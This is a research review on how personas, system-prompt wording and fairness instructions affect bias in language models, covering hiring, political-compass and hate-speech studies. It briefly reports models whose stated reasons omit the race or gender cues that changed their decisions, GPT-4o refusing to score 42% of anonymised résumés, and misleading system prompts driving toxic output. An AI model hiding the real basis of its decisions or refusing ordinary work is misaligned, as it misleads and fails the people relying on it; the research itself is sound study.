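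Feng and colleagues could easily have missed an improvement of that size. The scores they discuss are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about thirty questions per category, or 330 in all. A one-point change in the average would then be about three answers. Wang and colleagues used 29,246 questions. The two studies' scores also differ even without a persona. On questions about social class, GPT-4o mini's default score was −6.64% in one study and 46.7% in the other. Different questions, prompts or scoring methods could explain this, and until someone finds out which, the two studies' scores are not comparable.

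The findings on open text are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured overall tone and toxicity, while Feng and colleagues measured differences between groups. Halving toxicity for every group is a benefit, but it does not make the treatment of the groups more equal.

Bad personas had more consistent effects than good ones. Low agreeableness raised the average BBQ score of all three models Wang and colleagues tested, while high agreeableness lowered it clearly in only one and slightly in another. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Personas with "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness) consistently made stories more stereotypically male, while the HEXACO traits had mixed effects. In some cases, personality changed the stories more than an explicit gender label did.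 A deployer who gives the résumé assistant a persona therefore has reason to check its effect on women's scores, even if the persona is kind.

The check has to use the prompt's actual wording. When Zhou and colleagues reworded persona prompts, patterns measured with the old wording predicted the answers less well than patterns measured with the new wording, in all six models they tested this way. Changing only the examples or the country in the prompt often weakened the predictions less.

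### Telling the model whom it addresses

Information about the audience can enter a prompt without a deployer writing it, because some assistants remember what users reveal and use it in later conversations. Neumann and colleagues compared the effects of putting such information in the system prompt and in the user's message. They tested six models, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist" or "Hindu", based mainly on characteristics that European data protection law treats as sensitive. Some prompts stated the user's identity, and others implied it through tastes, habits and values.

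The models wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, and a program scored how negative each text was. For each group, Neumann and colleagues found the range of scores across audiences by subtracting the lowest from the highest. If a model's descriptions of centrists scored between 0.20 and 0.70 depending on the audience, the range would be 0.50. They averaged these ranges over the 50 groups, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. A positive difference means that descriptions varied more by audience when the audience's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user message.

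| Company | Smaller model | Difference | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's texts about centrists illustrate the largest difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model accused centrists of protecting economic inequality. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model accused them of lacking the courage to defend the nation. When the users stated these identities themselves, the model gave both a neutral description of centrists as people who draw on ideas from left and right. The range measures this kind of adaptation to the audience, not the gap between groups that Feng and colleagues measured. It depends only on the two most extreme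 of the 50 audiences.

The two versions differed in more than where the identity appeared. In one, the system prompt gave the identity and told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". In the other, the system prompt asked for a helpful assistant, and the user simply stated an identity. Some of the difference between their results may come from the added instruction and not from the position of the information. Some models, mainly smaller ones, took on the user's identity and began with phrases like "As someone living with a chronic condition", so a description of the audience became a persona.

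Neumann and colleagues also gave the models 40 decisions about who should get priority for something scarce, such as a loan, a childcare place or an organ transplant. Each decision involved four cases built from the same description, each with one detail changed to make it more pressing. The cases did not mention anyone's group, and only the identity of the person asking varied.

In the transplant decision, case A was medically critical, case B had an excellent organ match, case C had waited longest and case D had little support after surgery. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered in an imitation of African American speech and ranked the cases A, C, B, D. When the user stated this identity instead, it answered in formal English and ranked them A, B, C, D. Neumann and colleagues compare rankings with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the number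 of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four cases make six pairs, and only the order of B and C changed, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

Compared with giving no identity, stating the asker's identity in the system prompt changed the rankings more than stating it in the user's message did for all six models except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt only hinted at the identity, the larger models' rankings changed more if the hints were in the user's message. These results show that a patient's place in the queue could depend on who asked the question, which is unfair to the patient whatever the asker's identity. They do not show that any group received less, because the cases belonged to no stated group.

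### Whether obedience brings discrimination

Neumann and colleagues suggest that as models get better at following system prompts, they may become more prone to discrimination at the system-prompt level. If so, the training that Guo and colleagues used to strengthen the instruction hierarchy might make models treat groups less fairly.

The larger model from each company showed the bigger difference when the prompt stated the identity, by similar amounts (0.130 for OpenAI, 0.135 for Google and 0.108 for Anthropic). But three pairs are little evidence, and the companies differed more than the sizes did, since Anthropic's smaller model had a bigger difference than either competitor's larger model. The pattern also did not hold when the prompt only hinted at the identity. GPT-4o mini's descriptions then varied more with the system prompt, by 0.068, while GPT-4o's did not.

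Neumann and colleagues also did not measure how well each model followed its system prompt, and model size is not a substitute for that measurement. A larger model may encode more information about how socialists talk about centrists, or imitate socialists better, and its training may have differed in other ways.

Even if the larger models were more obedient, the result would have a less worrying explanation, because they would also have more fully followed the request to stay true to the user's identity. More obedient models should likewise follow a request for equal treatment more fully, although this doesn't show whether such requests work in practice.

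A direct test would compare one model before and after training in the instruction hierarchy, such as the two versions of GPT-5 Mini that Guo and colleagues compared. It would place the same sentence about the user in the system prompt in one run and in the user's message in another, without any request to adapt the answer. If the difference between the two positions grew after training, obedience would be a likely cause. If it stayed the same, the cause would more likely be another difference between large and small models, or the request to stay true to the user's identity.

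## Whether an instruction to be fair holds up in realistic use

If models that follow instructions well also follow an instruction to treat people equally, controllability helps fairness, and a deployer can protect job applicants by adding a sentence to the system prompt. Early experiments were encouraging, but the added sentence often failed in later experiments, which resembled real hiring more closely.

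### Simply asking

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell et al., 2023) tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Without an instruction, the largest models relied most on stereotypes when answering ambiguous BBQ questions. Asking for an unbiased answer reduced the 175-billion-parameter model's bias score by about 43%. When the model also wrote out how it might avoid stereotypes before answering, the reduction was about 84%. The request did not define bias, so the model must have relied on what it had learned about bias in training.

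The same model could follow more than one idea of fairness. In a test where it filled in pronouns for people in various occupations, it wrote mostly "their" when asked to avoid stereotypes. When the prompt gave the percentage of women in each occupation and asked for pronouns to match, its pronouns followed those percentages closely.

An instruction could also overcorrect. In another test, a law professor asked models whether to admit a student to a popular course and stated the student's race, sex, test score and grades. Without an instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend Black students than white students with the same record. When the professor asked it to disregard race and it reasoned before answering, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black students.

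The gap also depended on how long the model had trained on human feedback. With the instruction but no reasoning, it went from 15 points against Black students after 50 training steps to 10 points in their favour after 1,000, crossing zero at about 600. Ganguli and colleagues note that favouring a historically disadvantaged group may be justified in some settings. But the professor had asked for decisions that ignored race, so a gap in either direction does not meet that request.

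### Adding the details of a real job

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started from two earlier tests of decisions such as hiring, in which a short instruction had removed nearly all measured bias. They then made the prompts more like those an employer would use.

Karvonen and Marks asked models whether a candidate should get an interview. They used up to 120 real résumés from information technology, varying only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions: a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal, a stern warning against favouring or disfavouring any group, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about equal opportunity.

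With simple prompts, the average gap between Black and White candidates was 2 points or less in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page to the prompts. With Meta's description, the gap in the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 12. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of about 7 to 9 points. All the clear gaps favoured Black candidates. Women also did better than men, usually by a smaller margin.

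Mistral's gap between White and Black candidates is large in practical terms. Averaged over the four instructions, the model recommended interviews for 33.9% of White candidates and 45.5% of Black candidates. At those rates, with 1,000 equally qualified applicants in each group, it would recommend interviews for 339 White applicants and 455 Black applicants, a difference of 116.

A smaller gap can matter more when few candidates are accepted. Some prompts told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. With one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of White candidates and 12.6% of Black candidates. The gap is about 6 percentage points, but Black candidates were accepted twice as often. The rates come from 14 and 28 acceptances out of 222 each, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

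The wording of the instruction mattered, but no wording worked for every model. With the stern warning, which explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups, Mistral's racial gap was only 4 points, while Gemini's was 11. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from Meta's text, the gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same size, so that language was not the only cause.

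Every prompt contained an instruction against bias, so this experiment can't show how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions may have reduced the gaps or helped to cause them, as in the law-school test.

### Comparing prompts with and without the instruction

Instructions cannot be the only cause of these gaps, because similar ones occur without them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models without any instruction about fairness. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings, identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

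These gaps are much smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, but newer models may not be the reason. Even the 2024 models in Gao and colleagues' test had gaps of no more than about 3 points by race. The prompts in that test named the company and the job but did not describe the company's culture or limit the number of interviews. Running Karvonen and Marks's longer prompts on GPT-5.4 mini would show whether the model is fairer or the test was easier.

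Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared the same prompts with and without an instruction to disregard names and gender completely and not to infer gender from a name. Five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 60 résumés from 1 to 10. The résumés followed a standard Japanese format, and each appeared under twelve male and twelve female names. Without the instruction, résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. With it, the difference was 0.137 points, a change that was not statistically significant. The standardised gap shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 but grew in Llama 3.3 70B.

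Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tried adding a request for reasons and a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion that called for fair evaluation. Neither consistently reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons also made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

This work is weaker evidence about current models than its date suggests, because it began as a 2024 thesis and tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. Its bias score is also problematic. The score is 1 minus a *p*-value, which is the probability of finding a difference at least as large by chance. In a big enough sample, even a tiny difference scores close to 1, so an instruction could halve a gap and hardly change the score.

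### What the reasons and the names conceal

Karvonen and Marks asked commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before each decision. With Meta's description, Gemini's average racial gap stayed at about zero, but it was 7 points when the prompt also included a demand for candidates from the top 10%. GPT-4o's gap was about 4 points without that demand and 5 with it.

None of the stated reasons that Karvonen and Marks examined mentioned race or gender. They also found no mention of either in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasons for 63 résumés where changing the name and pronouns changed its decision. In one case, the model's stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her government experience involved transferable skills. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, with the stated reasons including his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

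A model's stated reasons are sometimes more informative. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used the same résumés to test seven models, with software that proposed possible biases and checked them automatically. They looked for attributes that changed decisions but that the reasoning cited in at most 30% of the changed cases. They found several such gaps, of about 3 to 5 points, in favour of women or Black candidates. For other combinations of model and attribute, the reasoning cited the attribute more often, so they excluded these. However, they counted a statement that gender was "not a factor" as a citation, and that would reassure an employer more than warn one.

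The software also found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B gave a 4-point advantage to candidates who spoke better Spanish, usually without giving that as a reason. An employer whose instruction listed race, gender and age would probably not have thought to add languages. Spanish is a qualification for some jobs, though.

Removing names before the model reads the résumés seems more reliable than asking it to ignore them. When Hoffstedde and colleagues removed the names automatically, nearly all of the gender gap disappeared. But the male and female versions of each résumé had differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical, and any remaining gap would have been random variation. The filter also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder replaced the name.

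Real résumés contain clues to race other than names. Karvonen and Marks took the names off their résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. They used two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, and two mainly White ones in the same cities, Georgetown University and Emory University. Mistral and Google's Gemma 3 12B favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points, and two other open models favoured them by 2 to 3 points. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also found bias when it tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural markers. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias, and small shifts in scores could decide who made a shortlist.

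### Removing the signal inside the model

Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise information about race and gender inside the model instead of asking the model to ignore it. Their method, a form of activation steering, moves each internal state only as far as needed to reach a neutral value.

At every layer, they used invented decision scenarios to find the difference between the model's average internal states for two groups. They adjusted it for how much each number normally varies and scaled it to a length of 1. This gives a direction *u* that separates, for example, the states for Black people from those for White people. The product ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ shows how far along that direction a state *v* lies. The neutral value *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The method then replaces each state with

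$$v' = v - \left(\langle v,u\rangle - b\right)u$$

Suppose a state has only two numbers, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the two groups' average positions along it are 1 and 3, so the midpoint is 2. A state of (4, 2) has a position of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, which is 2 past the midpoint. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.8, 0.4), whose position is 2. The subtraction doesn't change the part of the state at right angles to the direction, so information stored there is kept. The method makes this correction for race and gender at every layer and for every piece of text.

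In the realistic tests, the correction reduced all gaps to below 2.5 points on average over the four instructions, though gaps for individual combinations of model and instruction still reached 5.4 points. The college gaps also shrank, even though the directions used for the correction came from other material. This supports the idea that the models had inferred race from the colleges and did not merely prefer one college's reputation.

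Most models lost little general ability. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

The correction also changed how many people got interviews. With Meta's description, these were the average interview rates before and after it.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
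| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |

Mistral's gap closed almost entirely because Black candidates got fewer interviews, while Gemma's closed with both groups getting more. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but removing the gap alone should have left both groups between 48% and 59% in Gemma's case, so the correction must also have made the model more lenient. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust for that leniency.

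Employers who rent a commercial model could use this protection only if the provider offered it.

### An adjustable setting

A provider could let deployers choose how strong such a correction should be. Apple researchers developed a method for this called Direct Steering Optimization. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, used it to weaken the link between gender and occupation in models that process text or images. It changes an internal state *h* as follows:

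$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda\,(a \odot h + b)$$

Here *a* and *b* are lists of numbers that the method learns, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The deployer sets the strength *λ* between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. The method learns the change by trial and error rather than calculating it from average states. In training, an answer loses a point if it follows the model's usual bias for that occupation and gains a point otherwise. If the model's answers usually treat a doctor as a man, such answers lose points until the two kinds of answer are about equally common. Training also limits how far the model's outputs may drift from the original ones.

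In the text test, a model had to say whom the pronoun referred to in ambiguous sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". If the model gives the stereotyped answer 70% of the time and the opposite answer 20% of the time, its bias for that occupation is 50 points. Monteiro Paes and colleagues averaged the absolute difference across occupations. They also used sentences with a clear answer to check whether the model could still do the task. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

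| Method | Bias | "Don't know" when the answer is clear | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 10.9% | 72.7% |
| Prompt against bias | 44.3% | 12.6% | 72.4% |
| DSO, *λ* = 0.4 | 34.1% | 10.3% | 72.3% |
| DSO, *λ* = 1 | 6.6% | 17.9% | 71.6% |

At a strength of 0.4, the method reduced bias about twice as much as the prompt did, with almost no side effects. At full strength, it removed most of the bias but made the model more hesitant. This hesitancy was worse in the 3-billion-parameter version, where the share of "don't know" answers to clear questions rose from 13.6% to 45.6%. In a version of Qwen2.5 7B that handles images, full strength cut bias from 25.8% to 8.7%, but accuracy in identifying occupations fell from 96.5% to 80.0%. A strength of 0.2 cut bias to 15.4% and kept accuracy at 95.7%.

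Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that steering can raise or lower a model's average score on a test by at most *σ*√(2*f*(*λ*)), where *f*(*λ*) measures how far the steered model's outputs diverge from the original's. The constant *σ* depends on how widely scores can vary and is at most 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. If the divergence were 0.02, for example, the average score could change by no more than 0.5 × √0.04 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The guarantee is useful only while the divergence stays small on the tasks the deployer cares about.

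An ordinary prompt has no comparable setting. In the image tests, the prompt against bias hardly helped in four of the five models and raised bias from 30.2% to 39.2% in Llama 3.2 11B. But these tests covered only gender and occupation, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The hiring test also used pictures of people instead of résumés.

### When a person's group should matter

The law sometimes allows or requires an employer to take someone's group into account. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) includes two cases that an assistant would get wrong if it ignored religion. A shop that bans headwear for its staff can refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. A synagogue looking for an executive director may limit its search to Reform Jews.

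Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models can tell when groups call for different treatment. The correct answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them equally in the other half, so a model can't do well by always doing one or the other. They found that existing methods of reducing bias can backfire. For example, a prompt like the one Ganguli and colleagues used can make a model deny a factual difference between groups. Most fairness tests would not reveal this problem, since 32 of the 37 earlier ones that Wang and colleagues reviewed treated any difference between groups as unfair.

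The models may have learned about the relevant differences but not use them. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models faced with a complicated question about fairness fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone alike. It therefore has the model first identify any differences that matter in the situation and then decide what to do about them. This worked significantly better than asking for a decision in one step, on four benchmarks and with ten models, so a more detailed instruction can restore some of the attention to differences that a blunt instruction suppresses.

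Correcting internal states could cause a harder problem, because a model may be unable to use a signal the correction has neutralised. Karvonen and Marks say they meant to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not to erase all knowledge of them, and the small losses on MMLU suggest much of this knowledge remained. But they did not test cases where group membership should matter, and their correction did not cover religion.

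An employer could limit the damage by using the correction only for some tasks. Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering worked poorly against bias when it had to recognise relevant prompts from their content. This is easier in a résumé assistant, because the surrounding software can track whether a request is for a score or is a question about religious dress, and turn the correction on only for scores. The synagogue would still need another solution, since its exception concerns the selection itself. It could apply that restriction before the model scores the remaining applicants.

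## Rewording tests that measure steering, stability and group errors together

An employer who wants to give the résumé assistant a persona needs to know whether the model will follow it, whether the scores will stay stable when the wording changes, and whether errors will affect some applicants more than others. Most experiments measure only two of these. Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge training improved control and resistance to hostile text in one model, but they did not compare groups. Feng and colleagues compared groups under twelve personas, but they used other models and did not test hostile text.

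Such results can't simply be added together. Suppose that, over many models, controllability has a correlation of 0.6 with stability under rewording, and stability has a correlation of 0.6 with equal treatment. The correlation between controllability and equal treatment could then be as high as 1 or as low as

$$0.6 \times 0.6 - \sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.6^2)} = -0.28$$

More controllable models could therefore be somewhat less fair, even though both pairwise findings look encouraging. If the two findings come from different models, they don't limit how much less fair the more controllable models could be.

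A joint test has to use the same models throughout. It gives them several instructions, each worded in several ways that should make no difference, and counts errors separately for each group.

### An early warning from GPT-4

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, stereotypes, fairness and several kinds of robustness. In one test, each model continued each harmless passage 25 times, and a program scored the toxicity of the worst continuation from 0 to 1. With an ordinary system prompt, these scores averaged 0.13 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for GPT-4. With misleading instructions, they averaged 0.76 and 0.91. GPT-4 also agreed with stereotypes more often than GPT-3.5 when the system prompt pushed them to.

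Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done worse because it follows instructions more precisely. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the two models also differed in size and training. The misleading text was often in the system prompt, where a deployer's instructions normally go, so the result is better evidence of whether a deployer can override the provider's rules than of whether a stranger can override the deployer.

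GPT-4 was also more robust than GPT-3.5 to a standard set of deliberately altered texts and to unusual styles such as Shakespearean English. It was more accurate than GPT-3.5 when the test data were balanced between groups, but scored worse on fairness when they were not. Adding 16 balanced examples to the prompt made the models' predictions fairer.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) extends this kind of evaluation to models that reason at length before answering. It covers six aspects, including stereotypes and robustness to unfamiliar inputs, but not steerability.

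### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the template, the fixed text around a question, typically influences a model's scores for the next word more than the question itself does.

A simple measure of prompt sensitivity is the difference between the best and worst results from prompts with the same meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. This difference can only grow as researchers try more wordings, so it is hard to compare between studies. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is less affected by the number of wordings. It was slightly higher for the 70-billion model than for the 7-billion one, at 0.156 against 0.133, although the larger model performed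 better on average. Rewording can also change which of two models scores higher.

Bias scores are just as unstable. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) gave twelve open models 2,016 BBQ questions about gender in nine formats. The formats differed only in the task instruction and the capitalization of the answer letters. Bias scores could range from −100 to 100. On questions with a clear answer, the base Llama 2 13B model's score varied by 34 points between formats, but by only 8 when the prompt included four worked examples.

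Hida and colleagues also tried twelve instructions against stereotyping. Averaged over the formats, the same model's bias score was 9.2 without an instruction and ranged from 8.7 to 12.6 with one, depending on the instruction, so even the best instruction barely reduced the bias and the worst increased it. This was close to a joint test because it varied both the instruction and irrelevant wording and measured a group difference, but it covered only gender, in models that are now old. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tests more rewordings, running each bias prompt in 54 versions on three newer models.

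### Separating the persona from the wording

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest joint test so far in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They used the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire in which people agree or disagree, strongly or mildly, with 62 statements. The answers give two coordinates between −10 and 10, one for economic views from left to right and the other for social views from libertarian to authoritarian.

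The eight models were Google's Gemma 3 in four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 in four sizes, from 4 to 32 billion. Each model answered without a persona and as a left-libertarian, right-libertarian, left-authoritarian, right-authoritarian and centrist. For each condition at each of three levels of numerical precision, Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 prompt configurations. These varied the language (14 in all), the introduction, the phrasing and layout of the instruction, the answer symbols, the order of the options, and the length and wording of the persona.

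With the options in their standard order, a model that always picked the first answer would score about +4.4 on the social axis and look firmly authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the options and the symbols in equal proportions, so that such a model would score zero.

They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer, so they could calculate its average position and its uncertainty under every prompt. If *C* is a coordinate and *s* is a configuration of the prompt, the total variation splits into two parts:

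$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)] + \mathrm{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])$$

The first part is the model's uncertainty, the average spread of its answers when the prompt stays the same. The second is prompt sensitivity, how much its average answer varies when the prompt changes. Debevc and colleagues calculated both for each persona, then measured the intended effect as the spread between the personas' average positions.

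A model might have a 51% probability of agreeing with a statement under one wording and 49% under another. If agreement scores +1 and disagreement −1, its average answers are +0.02 and −0.02. The variance under either wording is 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996, and the variance between the wordings is 0.02² = 0.0004. The total variance is 1, almost all of it from the model's own uncertainty.

The intended effect of a persona can be large. Gemma 3 12B's economic coordinate was −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of free markets and −7.42 as a Marxist. The standard deviation of these three positions is about 6.0. Language was among the most influential of the irrelevant factors, and across the study it often shifted coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Shifts of that size are far too small to move this model from its Marxist position to its free-market one. But if two models' default positions differ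 by only half a point, a test in one language cannot show which is further to the left.

The model was also steady once it had adopted an extreme persona. When it took the Marxist persona, its economic coordinate had a standard deviation of about 0.5 across the configurations, though a score that close to the end of the scale has less room to vary.

In both families, the personas' positions moved further apart as the models grew, so larger models followed the instruction more clearly. However, language, instruction phrasing, option order and persona wording still had statistically clear effects on both coordinates in every model with more than one billion parameters. Longer persona descriptions moved the larger models further towards the extremes but made no difference in models below 8 billion parameters.

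Language can also affect how steerable a model is. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights. Gemma 3 27B was highly steerable in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in some languages but not others.

### Consistent answers can hide uncertainty

Operators can set a model's sampling temperature, which controls how often it chooses a less likely continuation. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the most likely one. In the example with one statement, the model would then always agree under the first wording and always disagree under the second. Its variance under a fixed prompt would fall from 0.9996 to 0, and the variance between wordings would rise from 0.0004 to 1. Someone who repeated the same prompt would get the same answer every time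 and might conclude that the model assigned it a high probability.

Debevc and colleagues found that, in the four largest models, lowering the temperature left the total variation roughly constant but turned part of the models' uncertainty into sensitivity to wording. This effect was much stronger in Qwen3 than in Gemma 3. At a temperature of zero, the résumé assistant would usually give the same résumé the same score under the same prompt, but replacing "score" with "rate" in the prompt could still change the decision on a borderline applicant.

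Qwen3's results also looked steadier when it reasoned before answering. The spread of its social positions across prompts was typically 44% smaller than without reasoning. However, its average economic position moved 0.33 points to the left, so its answers shifted as well as becoming more consistent. The two modes used different sampling settings, which may explain part of the change.

### A persona that models only half follow

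Strong answers can cancel out in a coordinate, so Debevc and colleagues also counted how often a model's most likely answer leaned in the persona's direction. A model that ignored the content of the statements would score 0.50. These are the results for the largest model in each family.

| Persona | Gemma 3 27B, economic | Gemma 3 27B, social | Qwen3 32B, economic | Qwen3 32B, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
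| Libertarian left | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Libertarian right | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The authoritarian left persona stands out because the models moved to the left as requested but did not become more authoritarian. Averaged over the seven models above one billion parameters, it scored 0.74 on economic statements and 0.48 on social ones. Liu, Diab and Fried found a similar difficulty with unusual combinations of identity and opinion.

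Refusals do not explain this result, since a search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of this persona's answers to social statements when the models wrote out their reasons. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for reforming offenders and tackling the social problems that lead to crime, a position scored as libertarian on the questionnaire. The models may have seen few authoritarian left-wing texts, or later training may have suppressed such views. The questionnaire, which has hardly changed since 2001, may also define the authoritarian left differently from the models' training texts.

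The centrist persona failed less obviously, making Gemma 3 27B's answers milder without moving them far towards the centre. The model strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with 61% of the economic statements without a persona and only 21% as a centrist, but the share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre of the compass whatever its persona, and its answers agreed with the requested direction about half the time. Someone who looked only at its coordinates could have mistaken this lack of response for political balance.

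### Hate speech by target group

Debevc and colleagues tested whether political personas affect practical decisions by having the same models judge whether English texts were hate speech against a given group. The 13,320 texts were divided equally among ten target groups, and half the texts about each group were hateful. Across the whole set, the estimated probability of hate varied with the choice of persona and with its wording, in each case with a standard deviation of at most 0.13.

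Differences between target groups were easier to see. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third and fourth columns of the table show the errors of Gemma 3 27B without a persona. The last column can be calculated from the model's published precision and recall because each group had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

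| Target group | Average AUC, eight models | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.69 | 4% | about 67% |
| Christians | 0.67 | 40% | about 25% |
| Black people | 0.58 | 20% | about 63% |
| Women | 0.57 | 41% | about 46% |

A moderation service built on this model would miss two-fifths of the hateful texts about women and remove two-thirds of the harmless ones about LGBTQ+ people. Either group could reasonably call this unfair, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference. All eight models had their highest AUC on texts about LGBTQ+ people or Christians and their lowest on texts about women or Black people.

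Gemma 3's average AUC over the ten groups also rose with model size, from 0.52 in the smallest version to about 0.69 in the largest. Every group gained, but women gained 0.09 and Christians 0.23, and the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 0.08 to 0.15. The larger model was easier to steer but less equally accurate across groups. The smallest model was close to guessing, which gives every group an AUC near 0.5, so the wider gap is weak evidence that steerability causes inequality.

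Debevc and colleagues pooled the effect of personas over all ten groups, and their table of results by group covers only the condition without a persona. The small overall effect therefore also does not show that models with personas treat groups alike. If a persona made a model stricter about texts on Muslims and more lenient about texts on Christians, the two changes could cancel out. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that personas can shift errors between groups in this way while overall agreement looks stable.

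In a second task, which called for neutral judgement, the models judged whether each of 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative view of its subject. The political personas lowered accuracy by an average of 9 to 12 percentage points, and the centrist one by about 3.

Debevc and colleagues describe both tasks as tests of sensitivity, not as a full fairness audit, which would need matched texts that differ only in the group they mention. They tested robustness to rewording but included no hostile text, so their results cannot show whether the more steerable models would be easier to attack. All eight models were small and open, and they came from two families.

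### Other joint measurements

No published experiment seems to test the same models with varied instructions, irrelevant rewording and hostile text while also measuring errors by group. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) comes close to doing this for rewording and groups. Two language models rewrote real complaints about banks and lenders in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, another remedy or nothing.

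On 1,000 new complaints, the share who got money differed by less than half a percentage point between groups. Yet GPT-4o mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5 mini did so 6.3% of the time. The gap between groups can stay small because opposite changes cancel out in a group average. If 20 complainants in 1,000 lose money because of a less educated style and 20 others gain it, the gap is zero even though the wording changed 40 decisions.

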